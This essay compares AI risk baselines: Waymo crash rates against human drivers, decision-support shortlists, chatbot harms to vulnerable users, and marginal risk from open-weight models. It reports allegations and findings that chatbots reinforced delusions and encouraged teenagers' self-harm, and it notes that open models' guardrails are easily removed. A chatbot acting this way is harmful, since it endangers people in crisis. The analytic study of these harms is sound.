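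Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the driverless side. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. They kept 159, about half of which they marked as "maybe". These judgements are subjective, but they fit the other information in the files, where the companies noted police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes judged reportable and 16 per cent of those judged not reportable.

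A more objective rule can make a comparison less fair. An analyst might count every crash after which a vehicle was towed, but companies also tow automated cars that have little damage but can't resume driving themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal files after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no driverless reversing crashes remained.

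### The results for Waymo

The two most recent sets of results agree that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers nearby.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes that a person would report to police | 68% fewer (60 to 75) | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer (68 to 89) | 82% fewer (79 to 85) |
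| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer (85 to 99) |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals. Those in the right-hand column are calculated from Waymo's counts as if the human rate were exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. The serious-injury result is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. Their analysis is independent of Waymo's methods, but it relies on mileage data from Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions may favour the companies' own cars. When Jang used a language model to read them, it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. People who read the same descriptions could make the same mistake.

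The two analyses agree about injuries overall, but their baselines for human drivers in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The gaps in Phoenix (1.95 and 1.33) and Los Angeles (2.49 and 1.73) are much smaller, about what Waymo's correction for under-reporting would produce. That correction explains only a small part of the San Francisco gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since it compares drivers on the same streets, but the example shows how much a human baseline can depend on the area the analyst chooses.

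Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. Jang, who included other companies, found that someone was hurt in 14 per cent of crashes involving an empty driverless car and 44 per cent of those involving an occupied one. For human-driven cars, the share was 66 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Having fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

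Some of the IIHS results rest on very few crashes. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, with an interval from 63 to 98 per cent, but only two such crashes occurred. Crashes involving cyclists were 19 per cent more frequent, but there were only three, and the interval ran from 62 per cent fewer to 269 per cent more. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86 per cent fewer crashes in which a cyclist was hurt. No one died in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

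The results also do not apply to driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies do not publish enough mileage data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

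### Sober drivers and newer cars

The human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. *Better Than Whom?*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that a well-engineered driving system looks very good compared with that whole population because it never drinks, texts or dozes off.

Suppose sober and attentive drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles but account for only half of crashed vehicles. Their crash rate would then be 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, of the average. On the IIHS figures, that would be 2.26 per million miles, compared with the average of 4.06. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be lower, but by 43 per cent instead of 68. A weaker system that crashed 20 per cent less often than the average driver would crash 44 per cent more often than sober and attentive drivers.

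The 90 per cent and the half are invented, because good figures don't exist. Police may note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Waymo has therefore compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The model can be used to estimate how such a driver would respond to a given hazard, but it can't easily provide a crash rate per mile, because no real driver is always unimpaired and attentive.

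A human driving baseline depends on the cars as well as the drivers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses a claim that Tesla's supervised driving system is about seven times safer than the average driver. The system went about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million for the average. But the average includes many older cars with no safety technology, and the paper suggests that Teslas driven manually with their safety features on might be a fairer baseline. If those cars went, say, 0.75 million miles per minor collision, the system would be only twice as safe. The insurer Swiss Re has similarly worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest generation of vehicles.

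### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two baselines for self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without them.

The first aim is stricter than a better-than-average test. British law already uses nearly the same phrase for people, who commit the offence of careless driving if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The average crash rate therefore reflects a good deal of illegal driving. In the invented example above, the system that crashed 20 per cent less often than average would pass a better-than-average test but fail the British one.

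The second aim can fail even when the first succeeds. Careful and competent robotaxis could draw passengers away from trains, and the extra traffic could increase the total number of crashes.

A competence standard also requires different evidence. A system can have a low crash rate and still badly handle a rare situation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Liu and colleagues measured the crash rate but also tested for 14 particular skills, and found that Autoware.Universe had 6 of them. Such tests can reveal a gap before anyone is hurt, but someone has to decide which situations a competent driver should be able to handle. Comparing a system with the average human crash rate doesn't require that decision, because the baseline is how people actually drive. Courts face a similar choice in negligence cases when they decide whether following industry custom is careful enough.

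### Cases the expert would have got right

When an AI system advises a person instead of replacing one, average accuracy can rise while some people become worse off. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require her to choose from it. The shortlist helps by removing tempting wrong answers, but if it omits the right answer, an expert who would have found it alone will get the case wrong.

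Suppose that a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients without help and gets 700 right. A system then produces a shortlist for each patient.

| | Right diagnosis on the shortlist | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right without help | 640 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong without help | 260 | 40 |

With the shortlists, the doctor might get 800 right. But the system would still harm the 60 patients in the top right-hand cell, whom she would have diagnosed correctly without it.

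The system could also harm other patients, depending on how the doctor reacts when the shortlist contains the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues first assume that an expert who would pick the right answer from a full list would also pick it from a shorter one. Under this assumption, the system harms exactly 60 patients, or 6 per cent. No experiment can confirm the assumption, just as none can confirm the assumptions about individual patients in drug trials.

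A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that experts are on average at least as likely to be right when a shortlist containing the right answer gets shorter. Some of the 640 patients might then receive a wrong diagnosis, but at least as many of the 260 would have to receive a right one. If H is the share of patients harmed, then

P(right alone, answer missing) ≤ H ≤ P(right alone, answer missing) + P(wrong alone, answer listed)

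which here means between 6 and 32 per cent.

Both calculations use only the decisions experts make alone, so a hospital can estimate the harm before it uses the system on any patient. The formula of Richens and colleagues instead starts with the decisions experts make after deployment.

A designer can reduce the harm by making the shortlists longer, but a list of every possible diagnosis doesn't help. Straitouri and colleagues let the designer set a maximum average harm and then find the settings that keep harm within that limit. They tested this on human decisions from two experiments and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

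### When nobody knows the right answer

That method works only if someone eventually learns the right diagnosis. MARIA, the framework from Chen and colleagues, is designed for work in which there may be no agreed answer.

Their example is an organisation that scores applications, perhaps for grants. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than, say, a point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. It can't check which process picks the right applications, because the outcome of each application depends on policy and circumstances as well as merit. Chen and colleagues therefore take the two-person process as a baseline with tolerable risk, and look for differences in three areas:

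- Predictability is how stable the scores are, for example when an evaluator runs the system again or rewords an application without changing its meaning.
- Capability covers results on general benchmarks, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost.
- Interaction dominance is how the systems perform against each other in games with simple rules, such as trying to change each other's beliefs.

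An evaluator gives both processes the same applications, measures whichever of these properties suit the task, and repeats the measurements to check their reliability. One process dominates the other only if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator should call the two incomparable and say what further test could settle it. Chen and colleagues advise saving expensive expert checks for high-risk cases where the human and the AI disagree.

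The method can show that a new process behaves differently from the old one, but none of its measurements can show that the new one makes better decisions. A model that gave every application a 3 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing good applications from bad ones. A model that had learned from the old reviewers' scores would often agree with them, but it would also repeat their prejudices. Chen and colleagues warn that measures of agreement may be invalid when one system has learned from the other's data. Capability is an ambiguous measure even within the framework, because they also treat it as a sign of how much harm a system could do if nobody controlled it. Their example covers only the first two of the method's four phases, so it does not yet show that the full procedure can identify the riskier process.

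### Is it enough to beat the average person?

The argument for accepting a system that beats the average person is that it prevents harm now. Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, average human drivers would have been involved in about 203 reportable crashes, and Waymo's cars were involved in 64. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they matched the best human driver, people would have driven those miles and crashed at the usual rate. Waymo defends its baseline similarly, saying that a comparison with all local drivers measures the effect on the status quo. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

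I find this argument strong when the alternative really is an average driver.

The average driver is a weaker baseline when the system replaces someone else. The benefit of taking a robotaxi home from a bar is larger than the average suggests if the passenger would otherwise have driven drunk, and smaller if they would have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data on human-driven Uber cars in San Francisco for this kind of comparison, but Waymo says that public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers still don't cover a wide enough range of outcomes.

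Other critics, such as Streetsblog USA in *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), think the average is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe", and Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether its software is ready for the road.

Self-driving cars can also crash less often overall and still hurt people whom a human driver would not have hurt. Crash rates can't be used to work out how many of Waymo's 64 crashes a human driver would have avoided. If a human would have avoided all 64, the cars would have prevented about 203 crashes and caused 64 others, mostly involving different people. An assessor should therefore compare rates for separate groups, such as cyclists and wheelchair users, as well as the total.

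Human drivers also make their mistakes more or less independently, whereas thousands of cars can run the same software. Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers has an independent 1 per cent chance of crashing in a sudden flood. About 10 will crash, and it would be very surprising if 30 did. If 1,000 identical cars have a 1 per cent chance of sharing a fault that makes them all crash, the expected number is also 10, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. The cars could have years of good crash statistics before a flood reveals the fault. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The suspension also shows an advantage of a shared system, since a company can withdraw or repair every copy at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

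A lower crash rate does not guarantee fewer crashes if people use the system more. On the IIHS figures, human drivers have about 3.2 times as many reportable crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. Robotaxis would reduce the total number of crashed vehicles only if they drove less than about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Empty trips between passengers count towards that limit, as do journeys that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the cars.

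## Users as the comparison class: average, vulnerable and unexposed

A chatbot can be good for people on average and still badly hurt a few of them. For example, a chatbot with 1,000 users might raise the well-being of 990 of them by 0.1 units each and lower that of the other ten by 5 units each. The gains would total 99 units and the losses 50, so the mean effect would be a gain of 0.049 units per user. An assessor who saw only the mean would conclude that the chatbot was mildly beneficial.

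The effect on one user is τ = Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the user's outcome with the chatbot and Y₀ is the outcome the same user would have had without it. An assessor can summarise these effects in several ways:

- The average effect is the mean of τ over all users.
- A subgroup effect is the mean of τ over users who share a stated trait.
- The worst-case effect is the lowest τ of any user or, in a less extreme version, the mean τ of the worst-affected 1 per cent.

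The effect on a subgroup depends on which trait the assessor uses to define it. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are women, including five of the ten who lose, and 100 users, including all ten who lose, have had a psychotic episode (a loss of contact with reality).

| Group | Users | Of whom harmed | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 10 | +0.049 |
| Women | 500 | 5 | +0.049 |
| Users with a past psychotic episode | 100 | 10 | −0.41 |
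| The worst-affected 1 per cent | 10 | 10 | −5 |

A randomised trial can measure the average effect. To measure a subgroup effect, researchers must also record the trait before random assignment and recruit enough people who have it. If a trial enrolled these 1,000 users, about 50 of those with a past episode would get the chatbot and 50 would not. With a standard deviation of 1 in the untreated scores, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.6, so the trial could easily miss an effect of −0.41. As with the two drugs, no trial can measure the effect on each individual, so none can measure the worst case.

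Assessors therefore often look for the worst case by testing the product directly. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Tests like these show what a teenager in distress could encounter, but they don't measure how many teenagers encounter it or what happens to them afterwards.

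Even with perfect data, evaluators would still have to judge whether 99 units of gain justify 50 units of loss. Under Richens and colleagues' proposed harm penalty, the imaginary chatbot stops being worthwhile once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds 0.98. At that point, a unit of harm counts about twice as much as a unit of benefit.

### What OpenAI counts each week

The largest published figures on chatbot users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people appear in more than one category.

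ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The shares correspond to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the same shares to a later total of 900 million users, which gives about 1.35 million and 630,000. These larger numbers reflect growth in users, not a new measurement of distress, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

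Population surveys produce much higher percentages. The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 5 per cent of adults seriously considered suicide in 2023 and 1.4 per cent made a plan. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a report that 23.4 per cent of US adults had a mental illness in the past year. These higher percentages do not show that ChatGPT users are one-ninth as likely as other people to plan a suicide.

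One reason is that OpenAI's figure is weekly and the surveys' figures are yearly. If the same people showed signs of planning every week, the yearly share of users would also be 0.15 per cent. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 × 0.15 = 7.8 per cent. The survey's 1.4 per cent lies between these limits, so on these figures users' risk could be lower than, equal to or higher than everyone else's.

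OpenAI also detects signs in text, whereas a survey asks every respondent the same question and a diagnosis requires a clinician. Many people who plan a suicide never tell a chatbot, and a novelist who asks about suicide may trigger the detector. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false positives can make up much of the total. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users have signs of psychosis, and that the detector finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the other 99,950. The reported share would be 0.07 per cent. Three in seven of the flagged users would have no signs of psychosis, even though the detector did not flag 99.97 per cent of the users without them.

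The rate varies even more with the question asked. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is about a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, but the survey covered any chatbot over an unlimited period, and it asked what the chatbot had said, as the teenagers remembered and interpreted it.

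Hospital records give a third kind of count. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026. Of 215,712 patients, 28 (0.013 per cent) had a psychotic disorder and documented chatbot use that made their symptoms worse. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the hospital figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of a week's users and of messages. The hospital figure is probably also too low, since it includes only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

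The records are more useful for showing who was affected. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose use of AI was neutral. This suggests that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, although clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode. Twenty-four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter and agree, but the number of chatbot users also grew over that period.

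### How many suicides to expect

The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, the yearly figure would be 112,000. An estimate that accounted for users' ages and countries would be better, and would probably be similar.

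These people used ChatGPT every week, so almost all of them would have used it shortly before they died. Some would have told it what they were planning. Finding a few such deaths, or even a few hundred, is therefore no evidence that users die at a higher rate than other people. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews news reports and finds at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. Journalists choose which deaths to report, so the number of reports cannot be used to calculate a rate.

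At the background rate, 1,400 people would be expected to die in a week. Even if all of them had a flagged conversation that week, they would be about one in 860 of the 1.2 million flagged users.

None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT caused 700 suicides a year, the expected total would rise by 1 per cent, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. If it caused 700 and prevented 1,400, fewer users would die overall, but 700 people would die who would otherwise have lived.

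The background rate also doesn't show what happened in a particular case. If a transcript shows that a chatbot explained a method or talked a teenager out of telling a parent, that is evidence about the death, whatever the rate among other users. Such evidence is seldom conclusive, because people in crisis usually have other troubles. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for example, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. To find out whether the rate is higher among chatbot users, researchers would have to link chatbot accounts to death records and compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

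### People who choose chatbots and people who don't

Surveys already make a rough version of that comparison for depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025, 54 per cent of whom had never used AI. On a symptom scale from 0 to 27, daily users scored about 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. The odds ratio was 1.54 at ages 45 to 64, and the association was not significant among people under 25 or over 64.

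These figures reflect who uses AI as well as what AI does. Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with AI making people depressed and with depressed people using more AI. Either explanation could account for their finding that personal use was associated with more symptoms but use for work or school was not. There is some direct evidence for the second explanation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that a large study that followed people over time found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

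Whether a survey finds a difference can depend on whether it uses non-users or light users as the comparison class. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, using a screening questionnaire on which a distress score of 20 or more suggests an elevated risk of psychosis.

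| Comparison | Mean score of first group | Mean score of second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used a chatbot or similar AI, against never | 13.9 | 13.1 | 0.9, not significant |
| Used it on the day of the survey, against earlier | 17.0 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| Six or more conversations a day, against fewer | 20.5 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Several times a day, against less often | 21.8 | 12.7 | 9.0 |

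Comparing users with non-users would show no difference, while comparing heavy with light users would show a large one. Both results would be right, because heavy users were only 13 per cent of all users and barely moved the average. The first comparison is also imprecise, since only 106 people had never used such AI and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower to 4 points higher. The remaining non-users are likely to become less typical as their number falls.

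Self-selection matters even when researchers can adjust for every difference in people's health, because those who choose a chatbot may react to it differently. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. A trial that gives chatbots to people who do not want them may therefore underestimate the benefit to those who do, and a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect a patient whose clinic offers nothing else.

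Using AI also changes who chooses it later. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI made participants more willing to choose one the next time, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. If a chatbot draws in people who would otherwise have confided in a friend, next year's users will differ from this year's partly because of the chatbot.

### The same users over time

Following the same people over time removes from the comparison the differences between those who use chatbots and those who never do. It also suits harms that develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, a change that a single survey or a test of single replies would miss.

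Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and continued intensive use was associated with lower well-being, even after adjustment for initial well-being. Less in-person contact statistically explained most of this association.

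Two features of the study weaken the case that the chatbots caused the harm. The researchers measured later use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same final survey, so a person who became unhappy during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot. Only 439 people answered that survey, so the study would understate the harm if those who fared worst were the least likely to reply, or overstate it if contented people had lost interest.

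Comparisons over time also need a group that did not use the chatbot, like the waiting list in the Therabot trial. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a purpose-built well-being app, loneliness fell even among students without the app, probably because they were making friends over the semester, but it fell faster among students who had it.

### What the trials compared

The best-known trial of everyday chatbot use has no unexposed group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The controls, text and free choice of topic, also involved using ChatGPT,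 so the trial could compare different ways of using it but could not show how people would have fared without it. Loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Journalists and researchers often repeat the trial's finding that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum instead of being randomly assigned a duration, so this comparison has the same weakness as a survey. The trial also included few really heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the one who used ChatGPT most averaged under 28 minutes.

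Two other trials found little average effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who spent a month with an AI that tried to build a relationship had no different emotional and social health from those who used other versions. Participants who discussed emotional matters with the AI ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results from this second trial, like those of the MIT trial, compare ways of using a chatbot.

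The strongest evidence from 2026 on life without AI comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' accounts for new messages. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

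The effect on loneliness is small and the estimate is uncertain. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3, and the result is compatible with anything from about 0.01 to 0.19. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the fourteen-day group (14 per cent), though an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they expected to feel.

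The participants were also a selected group. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it, and 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Participants who spent more time on AI each day gained no more from stopping than those who spent less, although those who had held an account for longer did gain more. The finding on daily use is a reason to doubt that heavy use accounts for all of the loneliness that other studies find among heavy users, though it may not apply to people who use chatbots for company.

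None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. At the general population's rate, the expected number of suicides in a two-week trial of 625 people is about 0.002. Researchers would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate over a year. For the rarest and worst outcomes, assessors will have to rely on health records, transcripts and studies of people already known to be at risk, despite their selection problems.

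### Whom the law has in mind

Legislators and judges also have to choose between the average person and the vulnerable one. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the usual yardstick is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice is unfair if it breaches professional diligence and is likely to materially distort this consumer's behaviour, that is, to lead them to make a purchase or other transaction they would not otherwise have made. According to the directive's preamble, judges use their own judgement of how a typical consumer would react, rather than a statistical test. A company therefore could not win simply by producing a survey of its users.

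The directive changes the comparison class when a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, judges consider the average member of that group. This protects children from advertising that would not fool an adult, but the test still relies on an average. In the imaginary example, 90 of the 100 users with a past psychotic episode gain from the chatbot. A judge who considered a typical member of this group would find a benefit, although the group's mean effect is negative.

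The EU's AI Act comes closer to a worst-case test. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities a person or a specific group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Harm to one person can be enough, and benefits to other users do not offset it. But the list of vulnerabilities is limited, so it may not cover an adult in a short crisis after a bereavement.

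In negligence law, a wrongdoer must take the victim as found. If a careless driver hits a pedestrian with an unusually thin skull, the driver owes damages for the whole injury, even if most people would only have been bruised. The rule determines how much the wrongdoer must pay, but the victim must still prove that there was a wrong and that it caused the injury. Courts may also reduce damages if the victim would soon have suffered the same harm anyway, so the victim's own background risk is relevant too.

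Whether a defendant was negligent depends partly on which victims it should have foreseen. In *Haley v London Electricity Board*, an English case from the 1960s, workmen digging a trench in a pavement laid a long-handled hammer near the trench as a guard. This was enough for sighted pedestrians, but a blind man's stick missed the hammer, and he tripped over it and fell. About one person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the board should have taken blind people into account. OpenAI estimates that about one in 670 users shows signs of suicidal planning each week, a proportion not much lower. A developer that publishes such a figure would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen these users, though a court would still have to decide what precautions were reasonable.

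American courts may soon face these questions. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many rival products lack.

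A week earlier, OpenAI had said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but 2 per cent of a million teenage users is 20,000, and the states' complaints concern the teenagers who come to harm. Many state laws follow the federal approach to deception, which depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand a company's claims or, if the company targets a group such as children, how a reasonable member of that group would. Under that approach, a court could find that OpenAI misled families about safety even if its teenage users were no worse off on average than other teenagers.

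## Other available AI systems as the baseline

In its answer to the eight states, OpenAI compared itself with rivals that lack its protections for teenagers. Developers also look at their rivals when deciding how strictly to guard a model against catastrophic misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a new model with the same abilities may add little risk. The baseline for marginal risk is then the AI systems that people can already use.

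### From open models to company policy

AI researchers took up marginal risk in a debate about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. The developer can't take the model back or monitor how people use it. In December 2023 a policy brief suggested judging open models by how much risk they add beyond that from closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

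Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk from that threat without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, in view of those defences.
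5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the method on two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of people who had not consented, they judged the marginal risk considerable. A Telegram bot using older techniques had already generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open models made it much easier for people without technical skill to produce images of a particular person. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread.

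The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing the individual steps. An analysis repeated today would have to start from a different level of existing risk and different defences.

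Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. They add that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out how the benefits compare with the risk and covers only known threats.

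One baseline is a world without any open models. A company measuring the harm its own model adds uses a different baseline, which includes every model except its own. The second comparison will usually give a smaller estimate of added harm, because other models can do much of the same work.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes comparing each open release with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. A developer could avoid the most intensive testing by delaying release until closed models had overtaken its own, even if its model was no less dangerous. The rule also compares capabilities but not mitigations. An open model that only equals a well-guarded closed one can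 add a lot of risk, because people can easily get around an open model's guardrails.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

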